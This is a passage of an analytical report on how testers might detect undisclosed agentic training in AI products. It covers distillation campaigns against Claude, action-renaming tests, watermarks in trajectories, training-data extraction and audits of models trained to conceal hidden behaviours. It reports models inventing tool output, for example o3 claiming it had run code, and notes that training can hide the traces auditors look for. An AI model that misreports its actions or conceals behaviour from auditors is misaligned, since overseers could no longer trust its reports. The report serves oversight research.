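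A tester can still judge whether a model plausibly picked up its agentic skill by accident. Accident explains very little if the model's training data ends before 2023. Accidental skill should also be strongest in popular public scaffolds and weaker with invented tools. A model that learned from raw logs in pretraining would have practised writing the environment's replies, which NVIDIA's models did not do. A product that tends to make up the output of its own commands therefore looks less like the result of a careful agent programme. The absence of this habit doesn't show that there was such a programme, because later training can remove it.

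### Copying another company's agent

Distillation gives a company many more examples of agentic work than web data does, and cleaner ones. NVIDIA does this openly. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned the company's Nemotron models on about 430,000 trajectories, most of them from GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

Other cases are in dispute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding and tool use, and that Moonshot also sought data for agents that operate a computer. It said that DeepSeek mainly sought reasoning data and used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

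In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The figures grew again in September, when Anthropic named seven companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table shows the five for which it gave volumes.

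| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Main material, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Reasoning on agentic tasks, software engineering and long tasks |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | Reasoning, and replies to Moonshot's own customers |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning, and replies to users of coding agents |
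| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, and the cleaning of copied reasoning |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed conversations and coding sessions |

The other two companies allegedly worked through intermediaries. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's use of Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Claude and OpenAI's models.

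An exchange is much smaller than a trajectory. If a forty-step run takes forty exchanges, 151 million exchanges would cover at most about 3.8 million such runs. That would still exceed the million or so trajectories in NVIDIA's midtraining mixture.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the account data, network addresses and payment records behind its claims. In February it attributed one campaign to Moonshot by matching request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which is fairly specific evidence of who sent the requests. The evidence about what the copying achieved is much weaker. Anthropic reports that its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

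TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly by the time it published. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back.

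China's Ministry of Commerce responded to a related US accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, published in translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the ministry says the US has no evidence and applies a double standard, since many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It adds that the interval between American and Chinese releases is very short, which would leave little time for copying. The short interval is some evidence against copying from the newest American model, but weaker evidence against months of collecting outputs from earlier ones.

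### What the accusations mean for a tester

If Anthropic is right, someone testing a company's AI service may not have measured that company's own model. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly looked for text that identified coding scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and sent some of those users' requests to Claude. Anyone testing DeepSeek's service through such a scaffold could have been measuring Claude. If the developer has released the weights, a tester can check by running them on other hardware and comparing the results with those from the hosted service. With a closed product, the tester can only look for sudden differences in style or skill between scaffolds.

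The accusations also weaken one piece of evidence about recovery from errors. When a test failed, Qwen3.5 and MiMo-V2.5 both made a valid new edit about twice as often after post-training as before it. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's outputs in Qwen3.5 and that Xiaomi collected them for future models, though it doesn't name MiMo-V2.5. If both models learned recovery partly from Claude, their similar improvement is closer to one observation than two.

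### Would a rule cover copying?

A rule that limits turns per attempt or what earns a reward would not cover distillation, because the student model only imitates another model's outputs. A rule against training on records of actions and their results would cover copied trajectories, including any that a company bought from a vendor.

Even that rule has a gap, because a company could keep the passages in which an agent decides what to do next, delete the commands and results, and describe the rest as reasoning data. Much of the material in Anthropic's September account is Claude's reasoning. A sensible rule would cover any text that came from an agent's run, whatever the company later removed.

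Using another model to prepare tasks is easier to classify, because a company that then trains its own model by letting it attempt those tasks is running an agentic training programme with some of the work outsourced. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and score training data.

### Signs of a copied agent

A student may copy habits that a task doesn't require. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated customer service. For each task, they excluded the tools that every successful model had used, then checked whether two models made the same optional choices, such as looking up a reservation before cancelling it. Their full score also covers what a model does after errors and how it reuses earlier results.

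To check that the score detects copying, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 of Claude's trajectories. Its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A simpler score, based on the sequences of tool calls, rose by about the same amount for both models, so it would not have distinguished copying from general improvement.

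Among released models from other companies, the reasoning version of Kimi-K2 was closest to Claude, with a similarity of 82.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 83.0%, and GLM-4.6 came next at 80.3%. The choice of tasks alone can move a score by as much as the difference between Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.6. R1's similarity to Claude, for example, was 78.6% in the main comparison and 81.1% on a random sample of 50 tasks. Yang and colleagues also had no released agent known to be distilled on which to check the score.

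A high score would be more convincing if it were backed by the other company's access logs or by a watermark that company had planted in its outputs. Even then, it wouldn't rule out a hidden agent programme, because many developers start by imitating a stronger model and then use reinforcement learning. A company that only copied should have no training environments, reward programs or large bills for running its own model through tasks, and an inspector with access to company records can look for these. An outside tester can look for skills on which the product clearly beats its likely teacher, since these would be hard to explain by imitation alone.

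### Seventy-eight examples

Xiao and colleagues argue that training a model to act as an agent takes very little data. They collected 60 requests from working developers and researchers and derived another 18 from changes to public code. Four doctoral students worked through each request with GPT-5 until they succeeded, and the records of this work averaged 42,400 tokens. Fine-tuning GLM-4.5 on these 78 records raised its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air rose from 17.0% to 34.3%.

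However, GLM-4.5 was already an agent, so the 78 records can't have taught it agency from scratch. Its developer had included agent trajectories in its training, and Xiao and colleagues describe it as a model built for reasoning, coding and agentic tasks.

The gain was also narrow. The paper reports that GLM-4.5's average in a wider comparison rose from 43.0% to 57.2%, but that average includes AgencyBench. The average of the seven scores from outside benchmarks rose from 42.1% to 45.6%. Xiao and colleagues recorded the training examples in the same command-line software they used for testing, so the model may have learned to work with that software more than it learned to plan. The example request they print, a Gomoku board game built in five stages, also closely matches one of the ten test tasks, so the training and test tasks may overlap.

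AgencyBench itself seems sensitive to the set-up. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored only 11.9% on it, although it solved 66% of SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's own tests.

A less favourable test produced a much smaller gain. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes fine-tuning the released Qwen3-8B to accustom it to the scaffolds and their tool formats. The training data were successful trajectories from a larger Qwen model, drawn from 500 software tasks and 500 research tasks. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 8.6% to 11.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 12.7% to 16.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research. The SWE-bench gain could be chance if each figure comes from a single run. Qwen3-8B may have had some tool training before its release, so these figures don't show what such a fine-tune would do for a model with none.

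Larger open fine-tunes can be considerably more capable. *ANTE* (2026) lists several that learned only by imitation. SWE-agent-LM-32B, built on the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solves 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Lego-32B solves 52.6%, but it was built on Qwen3-32B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on tool use. The finished weights of both models are public.

### Cheap training and third parties

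Small fine-tunes use very little computing power. The 78 records contain about 3.3 million tokens, and GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 7 × 10^18 operations for one pass through the data, even if every parameter is active. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what the smallest Llama 2 model needed for pretraining. A monitor who watched only for large training runs would miss a fine-tune this small.

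The records needn't come from the company's own agents either. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), where AI models design the training of other models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose 15,767 existing records of successful software repairs and rewrote their prompts, observations and submission commands to fit the new model's scaffold. The resulting model solved 59 of 150 validation tasks. Such rewriting also removes one of the easier clues to the records' origin.

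Someone other than the developer could do all this. A reseller might take an honest company's tool model, fine-tune it on downloaded trajectories and sell it under a new name. The opposite case is harder to spot: the question-answering company may have built its product on someone else's open model, which had already learned to act as an agent, and then truthfully reported that its own training involved only conversation, written problems and search.

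The breadth of a product's skill helps to distinguish these cases from a hidden agent programme. A small fine-tune seems to help mostly in the scaffold and on the kinds of task that its examples cover, so a reseller or a small team could have produced an advantage that appears only there. Good recovery from errors across many unfamiliar environments suggests a much larger programme, though another company may have run it. If anyone can identify the model that the product started from, the tester should run the same tasks on it. If that model does nearly as well, a small fine-tune has probably only brought out existing skill, which testers also do deliberately. If it does much worse, somebody added the skill later, and the tester still has to find out whether it was the company, a supplier or a reseller.

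## Tests for traces of agent training

Tests for traces of agent training look at the pattern of a product's successes and failures rather than its overall skill. For example, a model that learned to shop on one simulated website may have learned what each action does, or only which words to write at each point. It will score equally well on that website either way, but a model that learned only the words should do worse when a tester changes them.

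### Renaming the actions

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test called PIPE. The tester runs the agent on the same set of tasks three times. The first run uses the original action names and gives the score s₀. The second replaces each name with a synonym, such as "press" for "click", and gives s₁. The third replaces each name with a meaningless token, such as z1 or z2, and gives s₂. The environment stays the same, and each action keeps its full description, so an agent that reads the instructions can still work out what z2 does. A small program translates the new names for the environment and rejects the old ones as invalid.

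The score difference is

Δ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 − s₀

and a large negative value suggests that the agent depended on the original names.

Gu and colleagues used 16 environments from two existing collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. They tested the AgentLM models, which are versions of Meta's Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories, and a similar model, Agent-FLAN. They also tested four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models before and after fine-tuning them on AgentGym trajectories. The table shows some of the results. SciWorld is a text simulation of a science laboratory. Both collections include a version of the WebShop shopping site.

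| Model and environment | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14B, WebShop (AgentBench) | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 | −57.4 |
| Agent-FLAN, WebShop (AgentBench) | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 | −39.3 |
| GPT-3.5, WebShop (AgentBench) | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 | +7.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, WebShop (AgentBench) | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 | −18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, SciWorld | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | −7.0 |
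| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning, SciWorld | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 | −22.9 |
| Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning, WebShop (AgentGym) | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 | −6.0 |

Records of individual runs help explain the drops. In one WebShop task, a fine-tuned agent wrote "click". The environment returned a message that this action was invalid and that the agent should use "press", but the agent wrote "click" again.

A second measure, Interface Reliance, offers the agent a choice. The tester lists every action under both its old name and a synonym, and both names work. If n_old and n_new are the numbers of times the agent uses each kind of name in a task, then over K tasks

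IR = exp[(1/K) Σ log((n_old + α)/(n_new + α))]

where α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no preference, and 3 means that the agent uses the old names about three times as often. The logarithm stops one long task from dominating the result. For example, suppose an agent uses old names 20 times and new names never in one task, and a new name once in another. The two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but IR is 3.2. Gu and colleagues ran everything twice, with the old names listed first and then second, because agents may favour whatever comes first.

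In SciWorld, the four models' values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 before fine-tuning and from 2.7 to 7.7 afterwards. The agents therefore kept using familiar names even when the alternatives worked just as well.

### Renaming as a detector

Gu and colleagues designed PIPE to find out what agents learn, and they knew which models had trained on which trajectories. A tester with an unfamiliar product has to infer the training from a drop in the score. The published scores allow a rough check of how well that would work. Δ was below −10 in 17 of 64 results for agents fine-tuned on trajectories, and in 7 of 88 for the other models. A drop of that size is therefore about three times as common after this kind of training, but most results from trained agents don't show one.

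The size of the drop depends heavily on the environment. In SciWorld and AgentGym's version of the household game ALFWorld, all eight results from fine-tuned agents fell by more than ten points, and none of the 14 other results did. In SQLGym (database queries) and TextCraft (a crafting game), no fine-tuned agent fell that far. Gu and colleagues suggest that these two have too few actions for memorising names to help much, since TextCraft has three actions and SciWorld has 26. But WebShop has only two, and it produced the largest drops. A tester can't yet predict which environments will produce large drops in fine-tuned agents, and choosing the environment with the largest drop after seeing the results would exaggerate the evidence.

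Strong agents can also pass the renaming test. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's score on AgentGym's WebShop from 9.6 to 88.9, yet renaming the actions lowered it by only six points. When the actions were renamed, Agent-FLAN's score fell sharply on WebShop but rose slightly in three of the six AgentBench environments. This may be because its developers had tried to separate learning to follow a format from learning to reason, but nobody has tested that explanation. The change in score and Interface Reliance can also disagree. The AgentLM models' scores collapsed in AgentBench's WebShop, but their Interface Reliance there was about 1.

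Gu and colleagues class GPT-5-mini as untrained, meaning that nobody is known to have fine-tuned it on these trajectories, but it lost 18 points on one version of WebShop and 15 on the other. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, so the drop could be a false alarm or a sign of real training. In AgentBench's WebShop, the model handled synonyms and failed only with meaningless names, which looks more like trouble with an odd interface than dependence on the original one. In AgentGym's version, it failed with both.

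Qwen used reinforcement learning on tool use to train at least the 32-billion-parameter version of the Qwen3 models in the comparison. PIPE therefore compares models trained on a particular interface with models that weren't, and both groups may include models with agentic training. A positive result for the question-answering product would suggest that it was trained on that interface, which is a narrower claim than that the company trained an agent.

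The old names are better evidence than the score. In SciWorld with synonyms, the smaller Gemma model called old names 13.2 times per task after fine-tuning and 0.15 times before. Those names aren't in the new list of actions, so the model must have got them from somewhere else. But they are good evidence only if they are distinctive. In the database environment, the same Gemma model used the old format more often before fine-tuning (6.9 times per task) than after, presumably because that format is the usual way to mark database code on the web.

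For the question-answering product, renaming standard commands such as the one that lists files would mostly test knowledge that any model picks up from web text. A more informative test would describe an editing tool in plain words, under an invented name, and check whether the product uses the exact command names of a known scaffold. If the product repeatedly calls a tool that exists only in that scaffold and that the tester never mentioned, it was almost certainly trained on records from that scaffold. The tester would still have to find out whether those records came from the web, another company's agent or the company's own agent.

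### Training that hides the mark

PIPE tests for a weakness that imitation learning produces more strongly than reinforcement learning does. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model both ways on simple map and calculation tasks. They then replaced the tool names with random identifiers, or kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid using it. Both agents did worse, but the one trained by imitation made more invalid calls and lost more accuracy. PIPE could therefore easily miss agentic training that a company did mainly through reinforcement learning.

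Varied training data can remove most of the trace that agent training leaves, even when the agent learns by imitation. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of the training trajectories by rewording tool names and descriptions and by adding unexpected replies and fatal errors. On the forbidden-tool test, the agent's accuracy fell by 50 points without these changes and by 4 points with them. The model had lost 30 points on this test before any agent training, so the agent with varied training was more stable than the model without agent training. A tester who took stability as a sign that a model had no agent training would have wrongly concluded that this agent had none.

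Developers have good reasons other than concealment to train this way. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, collected faults that people had reported in real agent software, such as two servers offering tools with the same name. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on nearly 4,000 examples with faults of this kind. It was about as accurate on clean tasks as a model trained on clean examples (64.3% against 63.8%), and it handled the faults better. It also recovered more often when its first tool call returned an error such as a timeout, even though none of its training examples contained such errors. NVIDIA's mixture of trajectories from more than ten scaffolds probably has a similar effect. A clear drop after renaming is worth investigating, but we can infer very little from its absence in a product from 2026.

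### Invented tool use

Some models show apparent traces of agent training without any special test. In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. One possible explanation is that the model picked up this habit while training with a code interpreter and kept it after the interpreter was removed.

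Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, measured how different kinds of training affect a model's tendency to invent tools or their output. They gave the model no tools and asked it questions that it could answer only with a particular tool, such as "What is the current time in this village?" for a named village. Another AI model judged whether each reply contained an invented tool or invented output.

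| Model | Replies that invented tool use (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning on tool tasks, without written reasoning | 41.4 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning on tool tasks, with written reasoning | 90.2 |
| Qwen 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5.1 |
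| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 8.8 |

Training with tools and written reasoning greatly raised the rate. But the rate also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school mathematics problems, without tools, and it was high in the model distilled from R1, which DeepSeek said couldn't use tools. METR had also seen R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make up the results of commands. So if a company has declared that it trained a product to reason, that training alone could explain a high rate.

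A low rate of invented tools doesn't rule out agent training either. Qwen3-32B is known to have been trained with reinforcement learning on tool use, and it invented tools in fewer than one reply in ten. Developers can also train a model to invent tools less often. Yin and colleagues did this by rewarding the model for preferring honest replies, though it became somewhat less useful. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained on ordinary trajectories almost never refused a task after a fatal tool error, while one trained on altered trajectories refused 99.6% of the time.

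How often a product invents tools is therefore close to useless as evidence of agent training, but what it invents may be better evidence. If the question-answering product claims to have "checked" something, it could have learned that from ordinary human writing. If it writes a complete call in a particular scaffold's format, followed by a plausible error message and a second attempt, it has reproduced part of an agent trajectory.

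### Marks that the data's owner planted

A watermark gives much firmer evidence because someone put it in the data on purpose. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes ActHook, a method for people who publish or sell trajectories. The owner chooses a secret key, which is a harmless phrase such as "It is a thorny Issue.", and a harmless extra action, such as listing the files in a folder after creating one. In a small share of the trajectories, the owner adds the phrase to the user's request and the action at a natural point in the work. A model trained on this data takes the extra action more often when a request contains the phrase.

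The owner tests a suspect model by giving it tasks with and without the key. The detection score is q_k − q_c, where q_k is the rate at which the extra action appears with the key and q_c is the rate without it. Any added phrase might change a model's behaviour a little, so the owner also tries a sham key that was never in the data and checks whether the real key has a larger effect.

Meng and colleagues marked 5% of collections of 1,000 or 2,000 trajectories, so as few as 50 carried the mark. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one prompt and eight tries, the average AUC was 94.3. AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms, is the percent chance that a randomly chosen marked model scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. The share of accusations that would be correct can't be read from the AUC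 alone, because it also depends on where the owner sets the threshold and how many of the suspects used the data.

Detection on software repair also varied with model size. A 3-billion-parameter model learned the mark so poorly that the AUC was between 52 and 59, while the AUC for a 14-billion-parameter model was between 87 and nearly 100, depending on the type of mark. Having another AI model rewrite the trajectories left the simpler marks intact but lowered the AUC of one mark on software repair from 94.2 to 56.0. Further fine-tuning on clean trajectories weakened the mark only slightly until the amount of clean data exceeded about 60% of the amount of original data.

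More queries can make up for a weak mark. For a false alarm rate a and a miss rate b, the number of queries needed is about

n ≥ [z₁₋ₐ√(q_c(1 − q_c)) + z₁₋ᵦ√(q_k(1 − q_k))]² / (q_k − q_c)²

where z is a quantile of the normal distribution. (The subscript β stands for b.) Suppose the extra action appears 10% of the time without the key and 51% of the time with it. With a 1% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate, 14 queries are enough. If the marked data made up a tiny part of a large mixture and the key raised the rate only to 15%, the owner would need more than 660, which an ordinary account can still afford.

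All of this requires the owner to have marked the data before anyone trained on it, and a company that produces its own trajectories has no reason to mark them for an inspector. The key also has to be in the user's request. The owner of a published collection can put it there, but the owner of an agent that someone copies through its paid service cannot, because the copier writes the requests. A positive result would be strong evidence that a product's model had trained on one particular collection, though the supplier of the base model might have done that training. If the test finds no mark, the company could still have used any other collection.

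### Recovering the training data

If the developer has released the weights, a tester can try to make the model repeat some of its training data. Post-training usually introduces special markers that show where the user's message and the model's reply begin. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a model only the marker that opens a user's message and let it continue. The model wrote a user message, and often a reply as well. Many of these outputs closely matched examples from its post-training.

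They did this a million times with OLMo 2, a model whose developer publishes its training data, and compared the output with the 939,000 examples used for its supervised fine-tuning. Comparing the texts letter by letter would have missed at least 90% of the matches. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its solution but changed the incorrect answer choices, so the letter-based similarity was 0.70. A comparison of meaning, which uses another model to turn each text into a list of numbers, gave a similarity of 0.99.

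The method also got Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, to repeat some of its training questions word for word. This was surprising because reinforcement learning doesn't directly train a model to predict the questions. If the same holds for agents, a model trained this way on thousands of repository repairs might reproduce the task descriptions even if the developer never showed it a finished trajectory.

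A tester could sample a released model in this way and look for messages that list tools, requests to repair repositories, and long runs of commands. Barbero and colleagues could confirm their matches only because the training sets were public, and a company that hides agent training won't publish that data. Without it, the tester can't tell a remembered task from one the model made up. Sampling the base model and several models with known training would help, since if one produced far more agent tasks than the others, the difference would need explaining. Barbero and colleagues studied questions and answers, so it is unclear how much of a forty-step trajectory the method would recover intact. The method also doesn't transfer directly to closed products, because their developers insert the markers themselves.

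The next table compares what the tests require. An "ordinary account" is enough only if the product lets the tester describe actions or tasks in the prompt.

| Test | Access to the model | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming actions, or offering two names | Ordinary account | A correct guess at the interface used in training |
| Counting invented tool calls | Ordinary account | Results from models with known training |
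| Watermark detection | Ordinary account | The secret key of an owner who marked the data in advance |
| Recovering post-training data | Weights, or control over the message markers | The training data, to confirm a match |
| Comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning | Both sets of weights | Software that interprets the differences |

### How often auditors find what training left behind

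The last of these methods comes from research on auditing, in which investigators look for hidden effects of training without being told what they are. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such audits work using 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit to it. These behaviours are dispositions rather than skills, and nobody has built a similar collection of models with and without hidden agentic training.

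The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each target model and then submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them described the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a helper model to write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, where it might reveal what it concealed as an assistant. Tools that inspected the target's internal activity did worse than this tool, although they helped with some models.

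The training method mattered as much as the tools. Auditors succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against admitting it. The average fell to 22.2% for models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against admitting it. Agentic training consists of demonstrations and practice, so it may resemble the second, harder case. But someone checking the question-answering product already knows what to look for, unlike the auditor in these experiments.

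When Sheshadri and colleagues offered the auditor plain text completion without the helper model, it never tried this useful tool in two-thirds of runs. They also warn that their models may be unusually easy to interpret, because fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of a model. They report that in earlier work, an AI agent that compared activity inside models before and after narrow fine-tuning identified the subject of the training much better than one that only asked questions. In a real product, agent data is usually part of a large training mixture, so its traces may be far more spread out.

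AuditBench also can't show how often an auditor would report hidden behavior in a model that has none, because every model in it had a hidden behavior. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor did worse than with chat alone. So if the question-answering product said under pressure that its company had trained it as an agent, that would be very weak evidence.

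## How developers hold capabilities back from release

A tester can examine only the product that a company releases. If the question-answering product had failed to repair the repository, the company might still have trained an excellent agent and kept some or all of its skill from customers. A held-back capability is a skill that the developer's model has but the released product doesn't offer or show. Developers often hold capabilities back, usually for reasons unrelated to hiding their training, and some of their methods are much easier to notice than others.

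### Missing tools and short sessions

The most visible way to hold back a capability is to leave out something it needs. A product that has no terminal and ends every session after ten replies will fail a forty-step repair, however good its model is. The tester can see that the terminal is missing and can sometimes supply one.

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced a model that could produce text, sound and pictures, and showed sample pictures. At first, OpenAI released only the text output to the public, saying the other kinds needed more technical infrastructure, safety work and post-training. It released the picture feature ten months later, in March 2025. Until then, a tester who looked only at GPT-4o's own output would have concluded that it could write but not draw. OpenAI probably wasn't just holding back a finished skill, since its *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) credits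 "aggressive post-training" for part of the result, which suggests that the model improved in the meantime.

Usage limits can have a similar effect. When Anthropic restored access to its model Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on it. A tester with an ordinary subscription could have reached that limit partway through a set of long tasks.

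### Refusals, filters and substituted answers

A developer can also train a model to decline certain requests, or add a classifier, which is a separate AI system that checks requests and blocks some of them. The tester sees the refusal but can't tell whether the model could have done the task.

Fable 5 shows how much capability a developer can hold back from a release. Anthropic released it in June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which it offered to a small group of approved customers. When Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block flagged requests, the product made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. Mythos 5 was the most capable model at such work that Anthropic had evaluated.

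These filters also catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably benign, and that a June update made false alarms more common in routine coding and debugging. A tester should therefore count refusals separately from failures. If a product solves 56 of 100 tasks, fails 14 and refuses 30, its success rate without the filter could be from 56% to 86%.

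By default, Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user, rather than refusing them. At launch, this applied to cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation. Anthropic reported that it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because Opus 4.8 was answering the requests in cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on them.

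Suppose the strong model solves 80% of tasks, the weak one solves 60%, and a share f of tasks goes to the weak one. The product's success rate is then

p = 0.8(1 − f) + 0.6f

If f is 5%, the product scores 79%, so the substitution barely changes the score. If every task in the test belongs to a filtered subject, the product scores 60%, and the tester has measured only the weak model. A company that wanted to hide an agent could filter long tasks that require tools in the same way. The product would then use the strong model for ordinary questions and the weak one for repairs.

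Fable 5 notifies users when it substitutes the weaker model, but it also launched with a restriction that users couldn't see. According to Silicon Canals, a news site that quotes the product's documentation, Fable 5 made its answers less effective when it detected someone developing advanced language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If that means three requests in 10,000, a tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had about a 26% chance of triggering the restriction at least once, and might have mistaken the result for an ordinary bad answer. Outsiders knew about the restriction because Anthropic had disclosed it. AI researchers and developers objected within hours, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the company had backed down.

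### Models that most customers can't use

A company can also sell a smaller or separately trained model and keep its best one unreleased. Testers then learn nothing about the better model from the product, which has no filter for them to notice. The company's description of how it trained the product could still be accurate, because the agentic training went into a different model. Smaller models also cost less to run, so companies have an ordinary reason to sell them.

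The closest documented case is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that was on general sale when the company announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The AI vendor WaveSpeed, repeating Anthropic's figures, lists SWE-bench Verified scores of 80.8% for Opus 4.6 and 93.9% for Mythos Preview, which means Opus 4.6 failed about three times as many of these software tasks. Anyone who judged the company's best work by testing Opus 4.6 would have greatly underestimated it, although Anthropic hadn't built the model as a decoy.

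Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners that maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, explains that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic, its partners and its chosen testers published. An inspector could at least question the partners, who had used the model themselves.

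Models that a company never releases are the hardest to find out about. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. In August, Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described another model that the company used heavily for coding and agentic work but didn't plan to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

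Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on an internal test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors.

The broadest evidence about internal models comes from METR, which gained access to the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, the agents had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement.

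All four companies train agents openly, but METR's work shows that a company can have capable agents doing substantial work where customers can't see them. METR needed the companies' cooperation to study these agents. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* argues that the public needs more evidence about AI development inside companies.

### Ordinary reasons to hold back

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly for safety reasons, although it notes that its own safety policy didn't require the restriction. Cost and capacity also affect what developers release. Anthropic expected high demand for Fable 5 and planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks, then restore it once the company had enough capacity.

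Competition also encourages secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. So even invited assessors may be unable to show the public why they reached their conclusions.

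Developers may also have to withdraw a product to comply with the law. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls that required the company to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Someone who tested Anthropic's products between those dates would have found only weaker models.

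Companies restrict their products for many ordinary reasons, so a restriction by itself is poor evidence that a company is hiding agentic training. An honest tool company might limit sessions to save money, or block long chains of commands to stop customers from building agents with its product. But a block on long chains would be worth asking about, because it suggests the company thought its model might otherwise succeed as an agent.

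### Underperforming on purpose

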